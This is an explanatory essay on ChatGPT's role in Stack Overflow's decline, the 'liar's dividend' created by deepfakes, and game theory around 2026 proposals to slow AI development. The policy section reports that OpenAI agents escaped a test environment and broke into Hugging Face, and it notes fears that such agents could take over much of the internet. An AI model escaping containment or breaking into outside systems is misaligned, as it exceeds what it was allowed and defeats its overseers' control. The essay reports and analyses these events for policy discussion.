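Stack Overflow's problem is a lack of contributions. Programmers have posted questions on the site since 2008, and other users answer them for free. Anyone can read the answers later, so a person who solves one stranger's problem may help thousands of others. The archive holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers.

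Visitors to Stack Overflow posted about 60,000 questions and answers a week in 2022. Within six months of ChatGPT's release on 30 November that year, the number fell to about 40,000. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) examines how much of this fall was due to ChatGPT.

They compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, so two of the sites were a Russian version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese site. The other two covered university and research mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT handled poorly at the time. The researchers assumed that without ChatGPT, posting on Stack Overflow would have changed by the same percentage as on these sites. For example, if posting on those sites had dropped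 by 11%, a drop of one third on Stack Overflow would mean that ChatGPT had reduced posting there by about 25%.

The researchers estimated that ChatGPT had reduced posting on Stack Overflow by 25% after six months, and by 15% on average over the whole period. They consider 25% a lower bound, because some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT despite the restrictions there. Posting also fell most for widely used programming languages such as Python and JavaScript, which ChatGPT handled best. A general loss of interest in the site would not obviously produce that pattern.

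ChatGPT led both beginners and experts to post less on Stack Overflow. The votes that posts received hardly changed, so the lost posts were not just the worst ones.

This result describes a chatbot from 2022 and early 2023, and the decline since then has been far larger. The figure in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) covers new questions but not answers.

| Period | New questions |
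|---|---|
| 2016, the busiest year | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

Stack Overflow's busiest month was March 2014, with 207,204 questions. June 2026 had 1,076 and July had 1,442, each less than 1% of the peak. These figures exclude questions that users or moderators later deleted. Older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the real decline is probably steeper.

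### Other reasons for the decline

The number of questions had been falling since about 2014, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* points out. One reason may be that programmers who found an old answer in the archive didn't need to post a new question. Another is that many newcomers felt unwelcome. PPC Land mentions research in which 49% of 968 posts by new users ran into obstacles, such as getting no reply or being closed by moderators.

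In *Questions Humans Still Ask*, Poleg warns against attributing the whole decline since 2022 to AI, and also cites the 2023 moderators' strike and changes in Stack Overflow's rules on AI-written content. The strike began in June 2023, just after the period that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues studied, so it cannot explain their estimate, but it may have contributed to the later decline.

The older causes do not explain the speed of the fall. The number of questions fell by about 8% a year from 2016 to 2022, then by about 57% a year from 2022 to 2025. At the earlier rate, there would have been about a million questions in 2025, more than nine times the actual number.

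However, that gap doesn't measure AI's direct effect, because AI may have started a decline that would have continued without it. When fewer people visit, questions wait longer for an answer, and more people give up on the site, even if they don't like chatbots.

### Private answers and a shared archive

Suppose a programmer has a problem with a new piece of software. Writing a clear question for Stack Overflow takes 3 units of effort and leads to an answer worth 10 units, a gain of 7. Working through the problem with a chatbot takes 1 unit of effort and gives an answer worth 9, a gain of 8, so the programmer chooses the chatbot. But a public answer would also have saved 20 later programmers 1 unit of effort each, so the group gains only 8 instead of 27.

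If everyone makes this choice, the archive stops growing, even though the choice is sensible for each person. Workers who ask a chatbot instead of a colleague aren't behaving badly either. The volunteers on Stack Overflow may be as willing to help as before but have fewer questions to answer.

The example assumes that the later programmers need the archive. If a chatbot can solve the problem for each of them just as easily, the 20 points are not lost. Fewer people then do unpaid work for strangers, but everyone is better off, just as the drivers earned more once autosteering ended their turn-taking. Programmers seem to find AI useful. In Stack Overflow's own survey, which PPC Land cites, 84% of respondents used AI tools in their work.

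A stronger objection to the chatbots is that they learned from Stack Overflow's archive. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warned that fewer public answers would leave developers with less human writing to train later models. So far, models have kept getting better at programming anyway. An AI scanner found the serious flaw in curl in September 2026, when hardly anyone was posting on Stack Overflow. Stenberg notes that AI tools can compare code with its comments and specifications, neither of which requires a forum. Google has also opened a service that gives software direct access to about 40 million pages of documentation.

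But documentation does not cover everything. Programmers often discover through trial and error that two products don't work together, and they used to post the solution where anyone could find it. Now the solution may remain in a private chat. The company that runs the chatbot may be able to learn from it and pass it on to other users, but competitors and the public cannot see it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues see this as an advantage for whichever company attracts users first. A Stack Overflow answer carries a licence that lets anyone copy it, and other programmers can correct it in public, whereas a chatbot that gives one person a wrong answer may give the next person the same one.

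It is unclear how much programmers lose from this, because counts of questions do not show how many people still read the archive or whether new problems now take longer to solve. Wikipedia, another public good written by volunteers, has kept more of its audience. PPC Land reports that visits by people fell by 8% in a year, while total visits rose because of automated programs, which collect Wikipedia's text but do not become editors.

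Communities that offered more than answers seem to have lost less activity to ChatGPT. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, estimated that ChatGPT reduced daily visits to Stack Overflow by about 12%, but they found no decline in posts to programmers' groups on the discussion site Reddit. They attribute the difference to stronger social ties on Reddit. People there may also discuss topics that chatbots were less useful for, such as careers or news. The data end in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, so a decline there may have come later.

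On Stack Overflow, Burtch and colleagues found that newer users were the most likely to leave. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines at every level of experience, but they measured experience by number of posts, not account age. The loss of newcomers would matter most in the long run, because some people who come to ask a question stay to answer other people's questions.

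## Fabricated recordings and the denial of real ones

The curl team could ban people who sent false reports because every member could read the reports and see what was wrong with them. Many groups have no such record. They can punish a cheat only if enough members accept the same account of what happened, since it takes many voters to remove a corrupt mayor and many customers to put a dishonest shop out of business.

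Suppose ten neighbours share a repair fund and suspect the treasurer of stealing from it. Removing the treasurer takes six votes. Anyone who votes for removal and loses has to keep living next to an angry treasurer, so people who believe the accusation will vote that way only if they expect to win. Then a recording turns up in which the treasurer admits the theft. If each neighbour has an 80% chance of believing it, someone who does believe it has a 98% chance of getting the five other votes needed. If each has only a 40% chance of believing it, that falls to 27%, which gives even neighbours who are certain of the theft a reason not to vote for removal.

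A treasurer who casts enough doubt on the recording has in effect lowered the detection probability, although everyone has seen the evidence.

### What a recording is worth

A deepfake is a recording created or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the law professors Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the way deepfakes help wrongdoers escape blame by making it easier to dismiss real recordings as fake. According to an essay from the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, the dividend should grow as the public learns how realistic deepfakes have become.

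Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the amount of doubt that is reasonable. Let p be the probability that a neighbour gives to the theft before any recording appears. Let r be the chance that a recording appears if the theft happened, and f the chance that a fake one appears if it did not. After seeing a recording, the neighbour should believe in the theft with probability

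pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

If p is 0.3, r is 0.9 and fakes appear in 1% of the cases where nothing happened, this is 0.27 / 0.277, or about 0.97. If fakes appear in 20% of those cases, it is 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66. The next table adds a friend of the treasurer who starts at 10% and an enemy who starts at 60%.

| Belief before the recording | Belief after it, fakes in 1% of non-events | Belief after it, fakes in 20% of non-events |
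|---|---|---|
| 10% (friend) | 91% | 33% |
| 30% | 97% | 66% |
| 60% (enemy) | 99% | 87% |

A recording brings everyone to nearly the same view when fakes are rare, but when fakes are common, a friend and an enemy of the person recorded still disagree after watching it, even though neither is reasoning badly.

Nobody knows how common fakes are, so people go by their impressions. The treasurer therefore only has to persuade the neighbours that fakes are everywhere, not prove that this recording is fake. If fakes are in fact rare, the neighbours he persuades will let a probable thief go.

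Measured rates of fakes have been fairly reassuring so far. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) used a detector on images from three social media platforms and found that 5.9% of the election-related ones were deepfakes. In the example, 2.5% of recordings are fake when f is 0.01 and 34% when f is 0.2, so the Canadian figure is much closer to the low case. Most of the deepfakes were harmless or unrelated to politics, and the harmful ones drew 0.1% of views on X. But these were images from 2025, and people may fake incriminating videos more often than ordinary campaign pictures.

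### Politicians who call a scandal fake

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians benefit from falsely claiming that a real scandal is fake. It reports five survey experiments, run between February 2021 and November 2022 with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans who were no longer active, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Of the participants, 11,820 read about the scandal and 3,467 watched it on video.

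Participants then read a response that the researchers had written in the politician's name. One version dismissed the story by stressing how hard it has become to know what is true. Another blamed the story on political opponents. In four of the experiments, a comparison group saw no response.

Both versions raised support for the politician when used against written reports, the appeal to uncertainty by 0.17 standard deviations and the attack on opponents by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even members of the other party became more favourable.

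Only one of the four tests with video found a gain for the politician. It was 0.14 standard deviations, in November 2022, when the politician blamed opponents. Schiff and colleagues suggest that strong partisan feeling just after that month's elections may explain it. They also note that the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8% since the first test. If growing awareness of deepfakes caused the gain, the protection that video gave in 2021 may not last.

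The result for written reports is little evidence about AI's effect, because politicians could deny newspaper stories long before AI could generate them. In one of the experiments, support for the politician was 0.10 standard deviations higher after a claim of misinformation than after an apology, but not clearly higher than after a plain denial (P = 0.167). Claiming misinformation may therefore help liars no more than ordinary denial always has.

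It is also uncertain whether the claims worked by changing what people believed. In the last experiment, 44% of people who saw no response believed the politician had made the remark, compared with 35% or 36% of those who read a claim of misinformation. The earlier experiments, which used a vaguer question, found no clear change in belief.

### Tests with newer video

Video generators have improved greatly since 2022, and nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment with participants who are used to current ones. The closest replication, *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), used data from early 2024. Its 182 participants in Germany, mostly students, watched genuine footage of an American state politician slurring a speech. They then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake.

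On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the leadership ability of the two politicians in the videos at 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, and at 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. In the researchers' analysis, doubts about the footage accounted for about a sixth of this large difference. The rest could be due to the apology, which concedes that something embarrassing happened and may lower people's opinion of a politician whatever they think of the video. The study can't rule this out because it had no group that saw a plain denial or no response.

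More worryingly, after an apology that acknowledged the incident, participants were on average still undecided about whether one of the two genuine videos was manipulated.

A general warning about deepfakes can also weaken genuine evidence. In an experiment reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), people watched a real video of an actor playing a local official who admits taking a bribe. They rated his guilt from −3 to +3. The average was 2.18 among people who received no warning and 1.49 among those who had first read that deepfake videos exist, so most still leaned towards guilt. The warned participants were no more likely to call this video a deepfake, but the warning seems to have made them more cautious about relying on video at all. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had about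 39 people.

A politician can spread this kind of doubt without disputing any particular recording. *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), reports that in October 2026 France's president, Emmanuel Macron, accused foreign leaders of amplifying AI-generated images of riots in France but did not identify the images. He may well have been right, since fakes can circulate alongside real footage, but nobody can check a claim that doesn't identify any images.

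Fabricated recordings can also lead a group to punish the wrong person, and exposing the fake only partly prevents this. Clark and Lewandowsky told some participants beforehand that a fake confession was a deepfake. These participants still rated the official's guilt at 0.87, compared with −0.40 among people who watched a version in which noise covered the confession. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) found the same with 1,250 British participants and a fake witness who accused a politician of a hit-and-run. Someone who expects to be punished on false evidence has less reason to cooperate.

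### A bag thrown from a White House window

On 1 September 2025, a video spread online showing someone throwing a black bag and then a long white object out of an upper window of the White House. When reporters asked about it, a White House official said a contractor had been doing "regular maintenance" while the president was away. Bennett (2025) points out in *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'* that this reply implied the video was real.

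Hours later, President Trump told reporters that the video was probably AI-generated because the windows are sealed and bulletproof. Newsday (2025) reports that he added, "If something happens that’s really bad, maybe I’ll have to just blame AI."

Hany Farid, an expert in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed the footage and found no sign of AI. The shadows were physically consistent, the flags moved naturally, and the video had no watermark of the kind some generators add. The video was therefore very probably genuine. But the White House never said so outright or explained why its statement contradicted the president's. Neither news report identifies the contractor or what was in the bag.

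The episode shows that a politician can see how such a denial might be useful, but it does not show that the denial works. The incident was trivial, the president's own staff had already undercut the claim, and nobody measured how many people accepted it. The tactic is also not new. Schiff and colleagues mention a Spanish foreign minister who dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos" in 2017.

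Sometimes a leader's opponents raise the doubt. In Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president in good health was a deepfake helped set off a failed coup. The officers were acting together against a supposed deception, so disputed evidence can also lead groups to punish someone without good grounds.

### Looking for signs of AI

The most obvious defence against fabricated video is to look closely. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) had about 118 volunteers, mostly from technical universities, judge whether silent five-second clips of a person speaking were real. The volunteers recognised 76.0% of the real clips but only 52.6% of the fakes from recent generators. In two collections of mostly older deepfakes, they caught 74.5% and 69.8%.

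The 87 viewers in a study by Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, did worse, recognising 64% of real footage and 43% of the clips AI had generated from a written description. Viewers in the two studies therefore rejected between 24% and 36% of genuine footage. People are probably less suspicious in everyday life, because these viewers knew they were looking for fakes. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* tracked viewers' eyes and found that people search for anomalies once they have to judge whether a video is real.

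Detection software does little better unless its developers keep it up to date. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors, scoring each by the percentage of the time it would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip. Most scored close to 50, which is what guessing would score, and the best scored 69.7.

In the treasurer example with common fakes, the recording left a neighbour who had no strong view 66% sure of the theft. If the recording also looks real to someone with the volunteers' skill, the neighbour's confidence rises to about 76%. If it instead passes the best detector, set to wrongly flag real clips as often as it misses fakes, confidence rises to about 77%. Both figures are well below the 97% that a recording alone produced when fakes were rare.

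Retraining detectors helps, but unevenly. When the researchers retrained the best detector on clips from one newer generator, it scored at least 93 on three of the four commercial generators but only 70 on the fourth. Retraining it on clips from two other generators helped much less or made it worse on average. These gaps let a forger pick a generator that detectors currently miss.

### Provenance records and witnesses

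Other defences help establish where a recording came from. A provenance record accompanies a file and documents its origin. For example, a camera can sign each recording with a secret key, so that anyone can later verify that the file came from that camera and that nobody has changed it. The makers of AI generators can also add a hidden watermark to everything their systems produce. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) reports that OpenAI's checking tool found such a watermark in a popular clip of a police officer rescuing a bear cub.

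A watermark can expose a fake, but a recording without one isn't necessarily real, because some generators may not add watermarks. Watermarks are therefore little help when someone falsely calls a real video fake. A camera's signature can help show that the video is real. If a signature check accepted 90% of real recordings and only 5% of fakes, a neighbour who was 66% sure that a recording was real would become 97% sure after it passed, about as sure as if fakes were rare.

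These rates are invented, and signatures have weaknesses too. The record can get lost when people copy or edit a file, and a signed film of a fake playing on a screen would still carry a valid signature. A whistleblower may also remove the record because it could reveal who was filming.

People also have to read the labels correctly, or use tools that do. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked chatbots whether AI-generated videos were real. Even when the videos had visible watermarks, ChatGPT failed to identify them as AI-generated 7.5% of the time, and Grok 30%. Grok mistook the watermark of OpenAI's video generator Sora for the logo of a broadcaster called "Sora News".

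The law can require people to label deepfakes, but someone who forges a confession to ruin a rival will ignore it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required people who make deepfakes with AI to disclose that they did so, with an exception for obvious art and satire.

Fact-checkers usually combine several kinds of evidence. Lead Stories' *Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake* (2026) describes how they responded when a note on X claimed that a genuine video of the actor criticising two Californian politicians was fake. They traced the original upload from 2025, ran it through six detection tools and found press coverage of what Gibson had said. The upload and the coverage were probably stronger evidence than the tools' results, since neither depended on how the footage looked.

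Several independent recordings can also be strong evidence when each one alone is weak. If fake recordings appear for 20% of alleged events that never happened, a neighbour who is initially 30% sure that an event happened becomes 90% sure after two recordings from unconnected people and more than 97% sure after three. This works for a crime in a crowded square, where many people could record it. It doesn't work for a bribe in a private office, or if one forger makes all the recordings.

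When there is only one recording, somebody has to vouch for it. A witness who would lose a good reputation by lying gives others a reason to believe the recording, and inspectors can do the same for agreements between states. But a witness helps a group act only if both the friends and the enemies of the accused trust that witness. In a study by Schiff and colleagues, between 23% and 33% of participants in the comparison groups said they trusted the media, so a newspaper vouching for a recording may not settle many disputes between American voters.

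### Judging recordings by their source

Anyone could forge a letter or invent a quotation long before AI, so readers learned to ask who had published it. If viewers do the same with video, they could limit the damage.

There is evidence that many people already distrust recordings, though not always for good reasons. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on a recording from the war in Sudan that investigators had found to be AI-generated. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI. Commenters mostly judged the recording by who was sharing it and whether the story fitted their political views. Many rightly distrusted it, but their reasons would have led them to reject a genuine recording just as readily.

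In experiments by Schiff and colleagues, politicians who dismissed written reports of a scandal as fake gained around 0.2 standard deviations of support. If video becomes no more convincing than text, politicians caught on camera might gain roughly as much by doing the same. That would matter in a close election, but it would not put politicians beyond accountability, since scandals ended careers even when newspapers had only documents and witnesses.

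The loss would be greater for people who are not readily believed. A tenant who films a landlord's threats, or a passer-by who films a police officer hitting someone, has been able to convince strangers without having a reputation. If strangers believe a video only when a known organisation vouches for it, the tenant must first persuade one to do so. The ten neighbours can at least question whoever recorded the treasurer. Voters in a national election have to rely on journalists to do that, and many voters do not trust them.

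## Agreements to slow AI development

Rivals can keep an agreement only if each can find out what the other is doing. Forged evidence makes that harder. AI can also strain cooperation before anyone has misused it, because the larger the advantage rivals expect from it, the harder it is for them to hold back and to believe that others will. A company with a much better model than its competitors could take most of the market, and a state that gets such a model first could gain a lasting military lead.

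In 2026, heads of leading AI companies began to say that the industry should slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

### What a larger prize does

With the earlier payoffs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1) and δ = 0.8, cooperation lasts when the detection probability q is at least 0.25. Here, cooperating means developing AI at an agreed pace and defecting means secretly going faster. If a better model raises T from 5 to 9, the condition becomes

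q ≥ (9 − 3)(1 − 0.8) / (0.8 × (3 − 1)) = 0.75.

The rivals now have to notice three in four defections instead of one in four, although they are no less honest than before. Once T is above 11, even perfect monitoring is not enough. Perfect monitoring is also not enough at T = 9 if δ drops to 0.6, which could happen if companies expect the next few years to decide who wins.

A penalty can make up for weak monitoring. If a defector also pays a fine F when the other side notices, cooperation lasts when

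δq [ (R − P) / (1 − δ) + F ] ≥ T − R.

If T = 9 and only one in four defections is detected, the fine has to be at least 20 points, more than the 15 points a player gets from cooperating forever. If half are detected, a fine of 5 points is enough. These payoffs are invented, and nobody knows how much a company or state would gain by breaking an agreement on AI.

### Promises that a shift in power can undo

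The formula assumes that the victim of a defection can still punish it afterwards, which may not be true if the defector has become much stronger by then. The political scientist James Fearon analysed this difficulty in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which examines why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. One of his explanations is the commitment problem, in which a party cannot credibly promise to keep an agreement that it would later gain from breaking.

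Suppose two states share something worth 100 a year for two years. Each would lose 20 by fighting a war, and the winner would take everything from then on. The rising state would have a 30% chance of winning a war this year and an 80% chance next year. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120, which leaves the rising state with 40. Both would be better off if the declining state got 70 a year and the rising state 30, for totals of 140 and 60.

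The rising state has no reason to keep to this division next year. By then it could expect 60 from a war and the declining state could expect nothing, so the rising state could demand almost everything. Even if the declining state gets the full 100 this year, its total is about 100, less than the 120 it can expect from fighting now. The declining state therefore attacks, even if the rising state's promise was sincere.

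A state that expects its rival to have far more capable AI in two years is in a similar position. Even if it doesn't start a war, it may speed up its own AI development, steal the rival's models or refuse to sign any agreement that would lock in its disadvantage. A promise to share the benefits of AI later will not reassure it much.

A slower shift makes a bargain possible. If the rising state's chance of winning grows only to 50%, the declining state can count on 30 next year, the amount it could expect from fighting then. Since it can also receive up to 100 this year, it can now get more from a settlement than from war. This is an argument for slowing AI development even if nobody fears the technology. However, the agreement to slow down has the same weakness as the original promise, because a party that secretly breaks it may be too strong to punish by the time the others find out.

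### A race between developers

The best-known model of how competition affects safety is *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

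The teams in the model also differ in enmity (e), which is how much they mind losing. A team with e = 0 is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. At e = 1, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.3 without giving the other team a reason to try to overtake it. If it chose 0.5, the other team could win with a safety level just below 0.2, and would rather take that chance than lose. At e = 0.5, the leader can go up to 0.6. To win, the other team would have to go below 0.3, and it values a rival's AI that is safe 60% of the time as much as its own AI at 30%. In general, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so close races between hostile teams are the most dangerous.

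Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about skill makes disaster more likely. The table gives the risk of disaster, calculated from the model's equilibrium, for two teams whose skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| What the teams know | Risk at e = 1 | Risk at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own skill | 67% | 56% |
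| Both teams' skill | 67% | 42% |

In both columns, teams are safest when none of them knows anyone's skill, including its own, because no team knows that it is behind and needs to take risks. But in the right-hand column, teams that know each other's skill are safer than teams that know only their own. Real companies already know a good deal about their own models, so learning more about rivals would not always make them less safe.

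The teams in the model cannot make agreements, so this result concerns information about how capable a rival is. It does not mean that inspections are dangerous, because an inspector could report whether a rival is keeping its safety promises without revealing how capable its models are.

The model assumes that there is one winner, that safety work always slows development and that a disaster harms everyone. If several companies can share the market, losing the race matters less and the pressure to skip safety work falls. The model also suggests that a large lead is good for safety, because the leader can be careful and stay ahead. Fearon's argument suggests the opposite when the rivals are states, since a rapidly growing lead makes the state that is falling behind act early.

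### Proposals and promises in 2026

The proposals of 2026 differ greatly in what they would require and in how anyone could enforce them.

| Proposal | What it promises | Who could check | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | Nothing yet, but it asks for tools that would make a slowdown possible | Nobody | None |
| Anthropic's commitment, September | Outside evaluators get ongoing access to the company | The evaluators | Damage to its reputation |
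| White House Accord, September | Safety controls, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight | Auditors whom the companies hire | No legal penalty |
| Dario Amodei's outline for a law, November | Binding risk assessments, audits and speed limits | Evaluators and the government | Undecided, since no such law exists |
| Britain's "Manchester Compact", planned for 2027 | Human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and independent checks | Undecided | Undecided |

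The July letter had 1,134 signatories when it appeared, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The signatories worked for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing "automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that leads to the next AI systems. The extract in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* mentions "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", which applies to countries as well as companies. The signatories wanted a mechanism for a global slowdown that others could verify, according to Notebookcheck, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

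That summer, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its most advanced development in response. So a company can slow down alone, at least partly and briefly. But by early September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, a major new model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

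Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown a few days later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued for it because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He thought even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

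His plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access employees have, so they can check safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not require it to slow down. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), evaluators have since begun work at Anthropic.

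The second step may conflict with competition law, since rivals who jointly limit what they produce can look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support.

Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. Trent (2026) adds in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did too. They gave up nothing by expressing support, so their support does not show that they would slow down if the others did.

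If AI companies sincerely want to slow down as long as the others do, their situation is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, because only fear that the others will defect would make them defect. With the stag hunt payoffs that Dvorak and colleagues used, cooperating is the better choice when the chance that all the others cooperate is above 50%. If five other companies each keep their word with a probability of 90%, that chance is 59%. At 85%, it is only 44%, so even a company that sincerely wants to slow down will race. Reliable inspections could solve most of this problem without large fines, because they would give each company a reason to believe the others.

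### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. A company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

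None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord is a safety agreement, but it could later support a slowdown, because auditors who already know a company's systems could also check whether it complies with a limit on development speed.

The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed in December to form their internal teams, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. There is no deadline for completing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline without anyone having inspected a model.

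Breaking the accord has no legal consequences. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. He also told reporters that he might set up a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the administration's AI task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had already disclosed incidents before the accord. These disclosures are encouraging, but a company has more reason to admit to a break-in that the victim may discover than to a training run that outsiders cannot see.

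A company that breaks the accord could still lose customers, staff and political goodwill. In a September poll that The Straits Times cites, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.

The government also has stronger tools than the accord. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These interventions show that the government can restrict access to a finished model, but a company can still use the model internally to develop the next one.

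Amodei's November outline is meant to close this gap. It would put evaluators inside companies, let the government block risky training, and require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Unlike the accord, such a law would be binding, but only on companies under American jurisdiction.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says that Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a Manchester Compact on AI in 2027. The planned subjects are human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. A government could accept commitments on all of these without slowing its AI development.

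### Capture, China and the case for competition

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the charge that a leading company wants rules that suit it and keep competitors out. Audits and evaluators take a larger share of a small company's income than of a big one's, and a speed limit could protect whoever is ahead when it begins. Trent makes a similar point by comparing the word "frontier" to a moat.

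Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. Karpf points out that it was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. This is a reason to let someone else write the rules, but it does not show that Amodei is wrong about the danger. Karpf, who shares the worry about a race, roughly agrees and thinks the industry cannot regulate itself. Amodei compares the embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom governments place in banks. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the state can impose serious penalties. The evaluators have no such penalties behind them, so in the formula they raise q but leave F at zero.

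Sacks has also long argued that regulation could make America lose the race. CGTN (2026) quotes him as calling unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America". If American companies were a year ahead of Chinese ones and slowed to half their speed while the Chinese companies continued as before, the lead would disappear in two years. It would last longer if Chinese companies make progress partly by copying American models, because they would slow down too.

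Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He wants to seek an agreement on safety while keeping the export controls that restrict China's access to advanced chips. The controls may give American companies time to be careful, as the race model suggests. But China could see them as an attempt to gain a permanent advantage, which would make it less willing to trust a promise of restraint.

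Competition can also benefit the public. It has given people better and cheaper models, and a slowdown would delay any medical treatments that AI makes possible. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If the dangers of AI are small, a joint slowdown is closer to a cartel than to cooperation that benefits everyone. Much of the dispute over pacing is therefore about how dangerous AI is.

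Companies can also compete on safety, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He says Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then often become interested in the practice. If so, safety does not always reduce a company's chances of winning, contrary to the race model. But this is Amodei's account of his own company, and he still concluded that competition alone would not slow development enough.

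### What inspectors could see

Physical equipment is the easiest part of AI development to check. A few companies make nearly all of the most advanced chips, so governments can track many of them from the factory. Large data centres need a lot of electricity and cooling, which can show up in satellite images and grid operators' data. But these checks don't reveal what the chips are computing, and a data centre that trains a forbidden model may look much like one that answers customers' questions.

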